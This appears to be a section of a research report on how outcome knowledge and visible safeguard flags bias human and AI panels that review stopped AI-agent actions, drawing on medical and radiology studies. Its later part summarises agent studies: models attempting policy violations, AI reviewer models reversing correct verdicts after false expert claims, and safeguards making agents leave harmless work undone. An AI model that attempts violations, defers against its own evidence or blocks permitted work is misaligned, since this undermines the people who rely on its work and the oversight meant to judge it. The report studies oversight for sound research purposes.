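Experts reading a messy case file face a different task from students rating an operation with a stated risk of 8%. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested 112 practising anesthesiologists on 21 cases in which a patient had suffered a temporary or permanent injury. For each case, the researchers wrote an otherwise identical version with a plausible injury of the opposite kind. They randomly divided the original and alternate versions into two sets, so that each reviewer saw only one version of a case, and did not tell reviewers the purpose of the study. Reviewers rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

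In a simple comparison of real cases, reviewers could be right to judge the care of permanently injured patients more harshly, because those patients may on average have received worse care. Twin cases describe the same care, so any difference in their ratings beyond chance must come from the injury.

The share of "appropriate" ratings for care fell by 31 percentage points when Caplan and colleagues changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. Awkward editing cannot explain both changes. If reviewers had marked down the altered versions for being less believable, ratings would have fallen both times.

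In 15 of the 21 pairs (71%), reviewers gave significantly lower ratings to the version with the more severe injury. Ratings of the other six pairs may also have been biased, because the study could have missed a real effect. If half of the 112 reviewers read each version, a true fall from 50% to 30% would reach statistical significance only about 60% of the time.

These figures often circulate in a different form. A summary of Caplan and colleagues on PSNet, the US government's patient-safety website, states that reviewers were approximately 30% more likely to judge care substandard when the outcome was severe, which confuses percentage points with percent. If the share of "less than appropriate" ratings rose by 31 points, from 40% to 71%, reviewers would be 78% more likely to give that rating. Any 31-point rise must start from 69% or less, so the relative increase would be at least 45%.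 Some of the ratings may have moved to "impossible to judge" instead, so the exact relative increase can't be calculated from the published changes. It is safest to report the original finding that "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 points or rose by 28.

PSNet also describes the milder outcome as favorable, but every version of every case involved an injured patient. Reviewers' verdicts therefore changed with the severity of the harm, not with whether any occurred. This matters for stopped actions because reviewers have to imagine the harm. One who pictures the loss of a year of customer records may call the agent's proposal reckless, while another who pictures an afternoon of lost work may call it acceptable. Reviewers should consider severity when judging whether the proposal was justified, but they should base it on the range of harms somebody could have foreseen from the file, not on whichever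 one they happen to imagine.

Knowing the outcome may make a panel look more reliable. Cooper, in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, describes a talk by Frederick Cheney, one of Caplan's co-authors, about a related study in which pairs of reviewers independently read the same claim files and judged the care. Their agreement was fair to good for permanent injuries but slight for temporary ones. The better agreement could reflect a shared tendency to condemn care that ended in permanent injury. A high kappa from other reviewers who know the outcomes could have the same cause.

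### Adding a version with no outcome

Comparing two versions of a case that differ only in their ending can show that the outcome changes reviewers' verdicts, but not whether the good ending raised them or the bad ending lowered them. Separating these effects requires a third version that stops before the outcome. *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments* (Gupta et al., 2011) used all three versions with 587 emergency physicians and six cases, written to range from poor to outstanding care. In every case, ratings were highest after a good outcome and lowest after a bad one. Good outcomes raised ratings more than bad outcomes lowered them. In cases of intermediate quality, the bias was about one step on the rating scale, such as from "average" to "good".

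Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, adapted four of these cases for 191 Dutch physicians, most of them in emergency medicine. For each case, they randomly assigned physicians to read about a bad outcome, a good outcome or no outcome. In the abdominal pain case, the bad outcome was a perforated appendix. The table shows how many physicians called the care adequate.

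| Case and intended quality of care | Bad outcome | No outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference.

For abdominal pain, a bad outcome lowered approval by 40 points, while a good one raised it by only four. For chest pain, the good outcome had the larger effect, raising approval by 16 points, while the bad one lowered it by three. The most likely reason is that physicians who knew no outcome already approved of the care for abdominal pain, so a good outcome could add little, and hardly any of them approved of the care for chest pain, so a bad outcome could lower approval only slightly. This suggests that neither kind of outcome always has the stronger influence, despite the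 overall pattern that Gupta and colleagues found.

The three cases look more alike when measured in odds. The odds that a physician called the care adequate were about nine times as high after a good outcome as after a bad one for abdominal pain, eight times for trauma and six times for chest pain. These ratios are rough, with only about 60 physicians per version, but they are a reason not to assume that reviewers resist the outcome's influence when a case looks clearly bad.

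Plaum and colleagues also asked the physicians how likely a bad outcome had been, which is the question that matters for counting prevented harms.

| Average estimated likelihood of a bad outcome | Good outcome | No outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 7.4% | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| Abdominal pain | 20.0% | 14.9% | 32.4% |
| Trauma | 31.5% | 32.1% | 43.5% |
| Chest pain | 38.2% | 49.2% | 62.2% |

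Compared with being told no outcome, being told of a bad one multiplied the odds by about 2.7 for abdominal pain, 1.6 for trauma and 1.7 for chest pain. These multipliers are close to the average of 1.96 that Fischhoff found among students, so medical training seems to have given these physicians little protection. Good outcomes had no consistent effect. They lowered the estimate by 11 points for chest pain, barely changed it for trauma and raised it by five points for abdominal pain, though that increase may be chance.

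Unlike Baron and Hershey, Plaum and colleagues did not tell anyone the true risks. Their physicians may therefore have rated the care lower partly because they had come to see the risk as higher. Sending a patient home is harder to justify if the chance of a bad outcome was 32% than if it was 15%. In an ordinary review, hindsight bias and outcome bias would combine in this way, and no one could tell from a low rating how much each had contributed.

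Roughly a fifth of the approximately 870 physicians who were invited or heard about the study took part. Random assignment keeps the comparison between outcomes fair, but the physicians who didn't take part may be more or less biased than those who did.

### Written reasons do not reveal the bias

Panels usually explain their verdicts, but *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that writing an explanation neither makes reviewers more careful nor reveals their bias. In the study, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in Rotterdam, nearly all general practitioners, graded a trainee's reasoning in six short cases. Each case had two plausible diagnoses, and the trainee considered only one. In one case, the trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering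 a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovered in one version of the case and got worse from an undetected clot in the other.

Each supervisor read three cases that ended well and three that ended badly. The trainee had made the same mistake either way, but the average grade out of 10 was 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the trainee had missed the right diagnosis. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the average grade was a pass or a fail depending on which illness the patient turned out to have. Arguably, the higher grade was the less accurate one, because a good outcome made supervisors more forgiving of a potentially fatal error.

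After grading a trainee, supervisors wrote down what the trainee had done well and badly, then graded the trainee again without looking back at the first grade. Neither the grades (P = 0.85) nor the gap between the two versions changed. Supervisors were justifying a grade they had just given, which is different from arguing for the opposite outcome, but the result suggests that a comments box on the review form will not correct a biased verdict.

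Anybody reading the supervisors' comments would not have noticed the bias either, because about 97% of their points were about the trainee's reasoning, not the result, and that share was slightly higher after bad outcomes than after good ones. The supervisors listed more faults after a bad outcome (2.35 on average) than after a good one (1.80), but about the same number of compliments. Van Sassen and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier study by Zwaan and others, in which physicians found twice as many errors in an ambiguous case when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

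Each of those faults may have been real. The trainee did fail to consider a clot, and a supervisor who said so was right in either version of the case. An auditor could therefore check a panel's reasons one by one and find them all sound, even though the verdicts were biased. Detecting the bias requires having comparable reviewers judge the same file with a different ending.

### When the outcome made little difference

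The headache case in the Dutch study is one exception. Researchers at the University of Iowa, led by Arthur Hartz, found another when they surveyed physicians about malpractice cases in which a doctor had missed a diagnosis or failed to refer a patient to a specialist. Changing how the patient had fared hardly affected the share of physicians who thought the patient should have been referred, but changing the patient's symptoms affected it considerably.

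This is encouraging, but there is little evidence for it. According to Relias Media's *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases*, the survey included three variations of two closed cases. At least one variation changed the symptoms, so at most two can have tested the outcome alone. Physicians also read quotations from expert witnesses on both sides. These may have worked like the exercise of giving reasons for each possible outcome, by reminding physicians of both sides' arguments.

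The question may also have helped, because the Iowa physicians judged what should have been done for the patient, not how well a colleague had performed. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, found a similar split in focus groups with doctors who discussed a psychiatric case before and after learning how it ended. The doctors kept to the plan they had favoured, but their view of the case changed. Groups that learned of a homicide began to stress passages about risk to others they had earlier passed over, and groups that learned that nothing bad had happened thought much better of the original plan. These results are preliminary and come from only ten participants, who had committed to a plan before they heard the outcome, which would make anyone less likely to abandon it. Still, a panel organiser could reasonably ask "Would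 you have let this action run?" before asking for a grade.

In *Investigators are human too* (2025), Lea, Budworth and colleagues asked 212 people, including 41 experts in patient safety, to judge three hospital incidents. Participants also received the findings of an investigation. The researchers varied whether the patient had suffered little or no harm, severe harm or death. As the outcome worsened from little or no harm to death, the average rating of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 to 3.25 out of 5, and the average rating of how important it was to investigate rose from 4.09 to 4.73. Ratings of how avoidable the incident was stayed at about 4.0 for all three outcomes.

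Of these measures, avoidability seems closest to a question about prevented harm, so it is encouraging that its ratings were stable. But they were already high for the mildest outcome, which left less room for an increase. Participants had also read an investigation's account of the causes, which may have decided their answers. The experts generally showed weaker effects than other participants, though not on every measure. Six of the 41 experts recommended a punitive measure after little or no harm and ten did so after a death, a difference too small to support a firm conclusion.

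The patient's symptom does not predict whether the bias will appear. *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, a post on the emergency-medicine blog St Emlyn's, discusses a British study by Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019) that asked clinicians to rate the care in three cases in which the patient either recovered or died. Clinicians rated the care for a swollen leg "good" if the patient recovered and "poor" if the patient died. Ratings also fell sharply after a death in a headache case, but not in a chest pain case. Plaum and colleagues, however, found a clear effect for chest pain and none for headache. Whether the bias appears probably depends more on what the doctor did in each case, and how open that was to criticism, than on the symptom.

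### Ambiguous cases and middling decisions

Most of these results fit the pattern that the outcome changes verdicts most when the case file doesn't make clear whether the decision was good. Gupta and colleagues found a larger bias in cases of intermediate quality than in cases where care was clearly good or bad. Van Sassen and colleagues wrote all six of their cases to be ambiguous. Baron and Hershey chose the 8% death rate because a pilot study indicated that it would make the decision look difficult. The large effects in these studies therefore come from hard cases, and applying them to every file in a safeguard's log would exaggerate the bias.

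The chest pain case in the Dutch study is a partial exception. The care was meant to be plainly poor, but a good outcome still tripled the share of physicians who called it adequate. A clear case file limits how many verdicts can change in the expected direction, but a good outcome can still influence reviewers.

The mixture of files matters a great deal for a count of prevented harms. Suppose 700 of 1,000 stopped actions are as clear as the headache case and 300 are as doubtful as the abdominal pain case. With the physicians' estimates from the version without an outcome, the expected number of harms is:

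700 × 6.6% + 300 × 14.9% ≈ 91

With the estimates of physicians who had read about a bad outcome, it is:

700 × 8.0% + 300 × 32.4% ≈ 153

The doubtful files make up less than a third of the log but account for about 52 of the 62 extra harms. This example is pessimistic, like the earlier calculation with Fischhoff's figures, but an operator with limited time should still put most of the effort into protecting files like the one on the customer table, where the code search finds nothing and nobody is sure about the backup. A file on a command to erase the main production database needs less protection, since reviewers will probably call the command dangerous whatever they have heard.

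An operator cannot solve the problem by replacing the biased reviewers. Gupta and colleagues checked whether outcome bias was concentrated in certain individuals and found no evidence that it was. Seniority made no difference in the British study, and years of experience made none in the Dutch one.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short written cases that reviewers judged without consequences for anybody. A real panel has longer files and more time, which might weaken the bias, but it may also have colleagues to protect or a product to defend. Professionals seem to show outcome bias when something is at stake. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study by Lefgren, Platt and Price, which found that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was so narrow that they could learn almost nothing from it.

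## How a visible flag, and a harmless ending, change verdicts

The physicians in these experiments knew whether a patient had recovered or died, whereas reviewers of a stopped deletion know that a safeguard flagged it and that nothing bad followed. The flag leads reviewers to search the file for something dangerous and imagine what it could have done, which tends to raise their estimates of harm. The harmless ending may lower those estimates. Researchers have studied the effect of the flag far more than that of the ending, mostly by showing people the output of programs that check images.

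### The same ads with and without an AI judge's findings

One of the most direct comparisons comes from advertising, where Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied how people review the 15-second product videos that their company generates with AI. These videos often get details wrong, such as the position of a suitcase's wheels. An AI judge compares each scene with the catalogue photos and reports what looks wrong and when it appears. In this report's terms, each finding is a flag with a stated reason.

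Five of the company's reviewers examined 120 ads with these findings on screen. Two people later reviewed 60 of the ads with the findings hidden. One had never seen the ads, while the other, one of the original five, had reviewed them about two weeks earlier. The table shows how often they marked the product wrong in the 280 scenes of those 60 ads.

| Reviewers | Findings on screen | Findings hidden |
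|---|---|---|
| Majority of the original reviewers, compared with the average of the two later ones | 58% | 26% |
| The one reviewer who saw the ads both ways | 57% | 19% |

The 95% interval for the first gap is 24 to 39 points. The second row matters because differences between people cannot explain its gap. If this reviewer still remembered some of the findings two weeks later, that would have reduced the gap.

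Tiredness explains part of the gap. With the findings hidden, the same reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads and only 12% in the last 20, while the typical review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. But the gap was already large in the first 20 ads, where the reviewer had marked 61% of scenes with the findings visible. The gap also remained in longer reviews. Reviews without findings that took at least 4.1 minutes, the median time with findings, marked only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the original majority on the same ads.

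A log of stopped actions contains only flagged cases, so the flagged scenes are the best comparison. The AI judge flagged 68% of the 280 scenes. The published percentages imply that the original majority marked about 82% of those flagged scenes wrong. The two reviewers who could not see the flags marked 36% and 26% of the same scenes wrong, an average of 31%. At those rates, a panel reviewing 1,000 stopped actions would count about 820 prevented harms if it saw the flags and about 310 if it did not.

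### Finding real faults or following the judge

Some of the extra 510 harms in that example could be correct, because the findings may have pointed reviewers to real faults they would otherwise have missed. Agarwaal and colleagues caution that they cannot tell how many of the added marks were right or how much reviewers over-trusted the judge, because nobody labelled these ads independently.

They did have such labels for 120 scenes from other ads. People who had not seen the AI judge's output found 29 of these scenes faulty. The judge flagged 26 of the 29, but also 30 of the 91 clean scenes, so its precision (the share of its flags that were right) was 26 out of 56, or 46%. In the main review, people accepted 75% of its product findings. This difference could mean that they accepted far too many, but precision also rises when faults are more common. The ads in the main review may have contained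 more faults, since the judge flagged 70% of their scenes and only 47% of the labelled ones.

A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the judge made errors at the same rates in both sets, flagging 90% of faulty scenes and 33% of clean ones. If p is the share of faulty scenes in the main review, then:

0.90 × p + 0.33 × (1 − p) = 0.70

This gives p ≈ 0.65, and about 84% of the judge's flags would have been right. Reviewers who accepted 75% would then have been slightly too strict, and the two who worked without findings would have missed most of the faults. If instead only 24% of scenes were faulty, as in the labelled set, and the judge flagged more clean scenes, at most about 35% of its flags could have been right. More than half of the findings that reviewers accepted would then have been wrong. The published data don't show which case is closer to the truth.

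The review form may have encouraged agreement. Reviewers had to give every finding a thumbs up or a thumbs down before they could submit, and a thumbs up copied the finding into their own answer. Either choice took one click, but reviewers who accepted a finding did not have to describe the fault themselves. They kept the judge's description of the kind of fault on 91% of the marks they made by accepting a finding. A safeguard review that fills in "harmful" for the reviewer to confirm would have the same weakness.

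However, the reviewers rejected 153 of 187 findings about mispronounced words, perhaps because anyone can check these by replaying the line. They accepted 90% of findings about garbled text on a product but only 61% of findings about its shape, colour or markings.

The findings may also have made the reviewers agree more. Kappa for the product question was 0.61 with findings on screen and 0.17 for the two people who worked without them. The people and ads were partly different, so the findings may not account for the whole difference. Still, an organiser who picked the procedure with the higher kappa would pick the one that shows the flag.

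Unchanged agreement between annotators is also weak evidence that a model's hints had no influence. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hateful images and text, checked for such influence by having its annotators label 500 new items without hints. Their kappa was 0.57, against 0.59 with hints. The study concluded that the hints had a negligible effect, but kappa cannot detect a shift that all the annotators share. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used a more suitable design. Five annotators labelled each of 200 quotes without suggestions, and others labelled them with a language model's suggestions in one of three formats. Agarwaal and colleagues cite this work as showing that visible suggestions pull people's labels towards the model's.

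### Wrong computer prompts in radiology

Researchers can test whether experts defer to a flag or are helped by it by using cases in which the researchers know the flag is wrong. Radiologists have taken part in several such experiments, because many already work with software that marks suspicious areas on a scan.

The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. In it, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

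| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms. However, the researchers made up the suggestions and chose the error rate, so the figures measure how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, not how often a real product misleads people.

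Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine radiologists using real software and mistakes it had actually made. Each radiologist read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software and once without. In ten of the scans, the software had marked a harmless feature, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in an artery that can burst). Without the software, the three least experienced readers rated these features as certainly harmless in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they did so in seven, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of nine. The three most experienced readers rated the features as certainly harmless in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software.

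The two experiments therefore gave conflicting results on whether long experience protects people. Kim and colleagues had only three readers at each level, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Their senior readers also specialized in this kind of scan. An engineer who has run the billing database for ten years may likewise disregard a false flag on one of its tables, but few panels have such a specialist for every system an agent acts on.

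The same software also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Hiding a flag can therefore make reviewers overlook danger, which is the main argument against hiding it.

Two of the radiologists felt they would have to follow up on anything the software marked, even when they doubted it, because of the legal consequences of being wrong. Calling a flagged deletion harmless also puts a reviewer on record as disagreeing with a safeguard, and later events can never prove the reviewer wrong for calling it harmful.

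A strong enough warning that the software makes mistakes can reduce the effect. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) told participants, before they searched mammograms, about the drawbacks of relying on the software's prompts. A mild statement made no difference, but a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance.

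### When the machine's opinion is the only difference

A flag can also change how reviewers judge a decision, even when they know what it led to. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 248 German physicians to act as medical experts in a lawsuit. A standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy had harmed a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system had recommended one of the two doses, and her doctor had either followed or rejected the recommendation. The physicians rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same choice.

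Rearranging the four versions by the dose the patient received isolates the effect of the AI's opinion:

| Dose the patient received | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |

In each row, the dose and the harm are the same. The physicians nevertheless rated the nonstandard dose about three-quarters of a point lower when the doctor had given it against the AI's advice. The gap for the standard dose was smaller and could be due to chance. The difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant, so the results don't establish that an AI's objection lowers ratings more for unusual actions. Averaged over both doses, the AI's agreement raised the ratings.

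Some of this effect may be reasonable, because a good AI's recommendation is evidence about what a careful doctor would have done. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect is flag-induced bias.

Michael Bernstein and others found a similar effect in a study of mock jurors, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. When a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient if the case description mentioned no AI, and nearly three-quarters did if an AI had found the bleed. Giving participants the AI's error rates made them more lenient towards the radiologist.

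This result matters most when a panel also reviews actions that somebody approved after a safeguard flagged them. An engineer who overrides a flag and turns out to be wrong will probably look more careless than one who made the same mistake with no flag.

### Judging a test while knowing its result

When a panel can see the flag, its verdict is open to what medical researchers have long called review bias. Researchers measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing its results with the patient's true condition, which they establish by a second method called the reference standard. Review bias occurs when the person interpreting either the test or the reference standard already knows the result of the other. Catalog of Bias' *Review biases* notes that this knowledge has more influence on subjective readings, such as those of scans, than on numbers produced by a laboratory machine. In a review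 of stopped actions, the safeguard is the test, and the panel's highly subjective verdict is the reference standard.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, estimated how much this and other flaws inflate a test's apparent accuracy. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio:

diagnostic odds ratio = (true positives ÷ false negatives) ÷ (false positives ÷ true negatives)

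If a safeguard flags 80 of 100 harmful actions and 20 of 100 harmless ones, its diagnostic odds ratio is (80 ÷ 20) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) = 16. A useless safeguard, which flags harmful and harmless actions equally often, has a ratio of 1. Lijmer and colleagues divided the ratio in studies with a given flaw by the ratio in studies of the same test without that flaw, and called the result the relative diagnostic odds ratio. A value above 1 means that the flawed studies make the test look better than the others do.

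Across 218 evaluations of tests, Lijmer and colleagues found a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 1.3 for studies in which the person interpreting the reference standard knew the test's result. The 95% interval was 1.0 to 1.9, where 1.0 means no effect. In the example, a bias of this size would raise the diagnostic odds ratio from 16 to 20.8, about as much as if the safeguard had classified 82% of each kind of action correctly instead of 80%.

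The effect on a count of prevented harms can be larger than this suggests. The diagnostic odds ratio also equals the odds of harm among flagged actions divided by the odds among unflagged ones. Suppose a panel that could not see the flag would judge 40% of 1,000 stopped actions harmful, and that the whole bias falls on flagged cases:

odds without the flag = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.67

odds with the flag = 0.67 × 1.3 ≈ 0.87

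share judged harmful = 0.87 ÷ 1.87 ≈ 46%

The count would rise from 400 to about 460. At the upper end of the interval, 1.9, it would rise to about 560.

A later and larger analysis by Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) found a smaller effect. It covered 487 studies, none of them from the meta-analyses that Lijmer and colleagues had used. Comparing studies in which at least one side was not blinded with those in which both were blinded gave a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 1.1, with an interval of 0.8 to 1.6. The interval is consistent with both no bias and the earlier estimate of 1.3. Poor reporting weakened the comparison, since 216 of the 487 studies did not state whether the readers were blinded.

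Neither figure should reassure someone who runs a safeguard review. Both analyses compared results across studies, so other differences between the studies could have hidden or exaggerated the effect. They also averaged over many kinds of tests, including some that leave little room for judgment. Rutjes and colleagues warn that a flaw with no clear effect on average may still matter in a particular study.

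Doctors use expert panels when no single test can settle a diagnosis. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (2013) reviewed 81 studies that relied on such panels and found that only 31% blinded the panel to the results of the test under study. The true share may be somewhat higher, because 28 studies did not fully report what the panel could see. But 21 studies stated that the panel received all the available information about each patient.

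### Why picturing the harm makes it seem likelier

Reviewers who see a flag will usually try to work out why the safeguard raised it, and the easiest way is to imagine the action going wrong. Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without new evidence.

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), the psychologist John Carroll showed that imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Each group then considered its imagined winner more likely to win than the other group did. Carroll explained this by availability, the tendency to judge events as more likely when they come to mind easily, as a Carter victory does for someone who has just pictured one.

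Derek Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed a different account. In his account, people have to treat an event as true for a while to imagine or explain it, and they then interpret the evidence from that point of view. When they are asked how likely the event is, they find it hard to return to a neutral position. Fischhoff thought something similar happened when people learned an outcome, but Carroll's participants had not learned one.

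For the customer table, this suggests that the safeguard's wording can affect the reviewer's verdict. A reviewer who reads only that the safeguard stopped a delete command has to imagine how the deletion could cause harm. The warning "may destroy data needed for customer billing" supplies that explanation, even if the safeguard never checked that a billing job existed.

Picturing harm can also make the danger look obvious afterwards. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once jurors can see an abnormality that has been pointed out to them on an X-ray, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be forgiven for missing it. Reviewers who know what the safeguard flagged may similarly wonder how the agent could have proposed the action.

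### When nothing bad happened

The best evidence that a harmless ending can instead make verdicts more lenient comes from research on near misses, events in which only luck prevented a disaster. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley had people evaluate the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager much closer to the successful one than to the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk, although everyone had the same information about its probability. They seem to have felt that the danger was smaller because it had caused no harm before.

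With a stopped deletion, as with a near miss, something dangerous may have been about to happen and nothing did. Surviving a near miss is at least weak evidence that the danger doesn't always end in disaster, but the lack of harm after a stopped deletion isn't, because the deletion never ran. If reviewers discount near misses too much, they could easily make the same mistake with stopped actions, where it is less justified.

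People who evaluate AI models can make the same mistake. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) recorded both the violations that models attempted and those that took effect. Under one kind of pressure, Llama 3.1 had an attempt rate of 82% but an effect rate of 41%, because the test environment blocked the other attempts. An evaluator who counted only the violations that took effect would have missed half of the attempts.

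The delay and unfinished work a stop causes, on the other hand, are easy to see. Dai and Wang found that in 55 of their 300 guarded runs, the agent left some harmless work undone because of the safeguard's rules. The engineer in the deletion example knows how long it took to free the space some other way, but can only guess what the deletion would have destroyed. After fifty such stops, the safeguard may look like a nuisance even if a few of them prevented serious damage.

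The size of this downward effect is unknown. In the Dutch study of emergency cases, learning of a good outcome did not consistently lower physicians' estimates of risk compared with being told no outcome, so a harmless ending may affect verdicts on likelihood less than the near-miss experiments suggest. It may affect verdicts on justification more, since Dillon and Tinsley's participants rated a manager's performance. The timing of the review probably matters too. An engineer who handles the alert the next morning can see the undamaged database, whereas a panel that meets three months later has a case file in which the flag may be the most prominent item.

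### What studies of agents add

No published experiment appears to compare human experts' verdicts on the same stopped agent actions with and without the flag. Two studies from November 2026 come close in different ways.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested how a false flag affects reviews of agents' work, but the reviewers were AI models. They could read the agent's full record, run code and query databases before deciding whether the agent had completed its task. The researchers then repeated each review with one added sentence saying that a domain expert had already examined the run and reached the opposite verdict. Across four models and five sets of tasks, this sentence overturned up to 40% of the initially correct verdicts.

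In one example, an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. The reviewing model confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but still failed the agent because it deferred to the supposed expert. For two of the four models, both made by Anthropic, at least two-thirds of the harmful reversals followed this pattern. These two models changed their verdicts more often when they had investigated for longer, while the other two changed theirs less often.

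On four of the five sets of tasks, a false note that the agent had failed overturned more correct verdicts than a false note that it had succeeded. The exception was a set of software repairs, where the record often included passing tests. Asserting that a fault was present had much more effect than asking the model to check for one, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". A claim from a domain expert was more persuasive than one from an earlier AI judge. Even an offhand remark by someone who admitted they had only skimmed the run reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

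These results apply directly to operators who use a language model as a reviewer. They are only suggestive for human panels, although they are consistent with the radiology experiments in which people abandoned readings they would otherwise have got right.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied people, but showed them no flag. The study asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions that an agent had proposed, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent was about to send a file it had built from raw invoices. Volunteers who saw only a short description of each action approved 55.0% of the forbidden ones. Those who also saw the user's restriction and a log of the agent's earlier steps approved 32.5%. Another group saw the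 same facts as in the log, plus a sentence connecting them, for example one saying that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. They approved 24.2%, though the difference from the log group could be due to chance.

None of the interfaces told the volunteers whether an action was forbidden, so the result measures how much danger people miss when they lack facts or have to piece them together. Such misses complicate any comparison of reviews with and without a flag, because a safeguard's stated reason often includes a fact the reviewer had overlooked as well as an opinion about it. After reading "blocked as dangerous because the file contains raw invoices", a panel may call more actions harmful because it has learned about the invoices, because it defers to the safeguard, or both. Separating the two effects would require a third version of the case file that mentions the invoices but not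 the flag.

A visible flag probably raises the number of stopped actions that reviewers call harmful, especially when the case file is ambiguous and the safeguard gives a confident reason. The size of the increase is uncertain. If a panel would count 310 prevented harms in 1,000 stops without seeing the flags, the average bias that Rutjes and colleagues estimated would raise the count to about 330, while an effect as large as the one in the ad reviews would raise it to about 820. That range is too wide for a standard correction, so an operator who wants to correct a count has to measure the effect in its own panel.

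## Deciding what reviewers may be told

If a panel gives different verdicts with and without the flag, the operator still has to decide which verdicts to use. Flags and outcomes are evidence, and some philosophers and legal scholars argue that people often reason well when they revise a judgment because of them. If so, hiding the flag could make a review worse.

### The case for learning from the outcome

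Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that it is often rational to think the earlier evidence for an event was stronger once one knows that the event happened. One reason, which Baron and Hershey also accept, is that outsiders rarely have all the evidence. A juror who reads a short summary of a train derailment doesn't know what a railway employee noticed over years of working on the line. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so the derailment is some reason to think that the employee saw signs of danger.

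*Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) draws the same inference, but only when the people being judged were in a position to know more than the judge and are now unable or unwilling to reveal all of it.

Hedden also argues that someone who has all the evidence can still be unsure what it supports. Suppose an engineer can read the results of a code search in two ways. On one reading, the chance that something still uses the customer table is 40%, and on the other it is 10%. If both seem equally good, the engineer's estimate is 25%. The engineer then learns that a billing job did use the table. This was four times as likely on the 40% reading, which now deserves a weight of 80%:

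0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 10% = 34%

The engineer should therefore conclude that the search results pointed to a 34% chance all along. In general, the justified rise is the variance of the estimates the engineer considers possible divided by their average. Here the standard deviation is 15 points and the average is 25, so the rise is 15² ÷ 25 = 9 points.

Under this formula, Fischhoff's first experiment looks like weaker evidence of bias. With four possible outcomes, the average estimate was 25%, and learning the outcome raised the estimate for it by an average of 10.8 points. That rise would be justified if the students' uncertainty about what the passage implied had a standard deviation of about 16 points, which doesn't seem excessive for a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar war.

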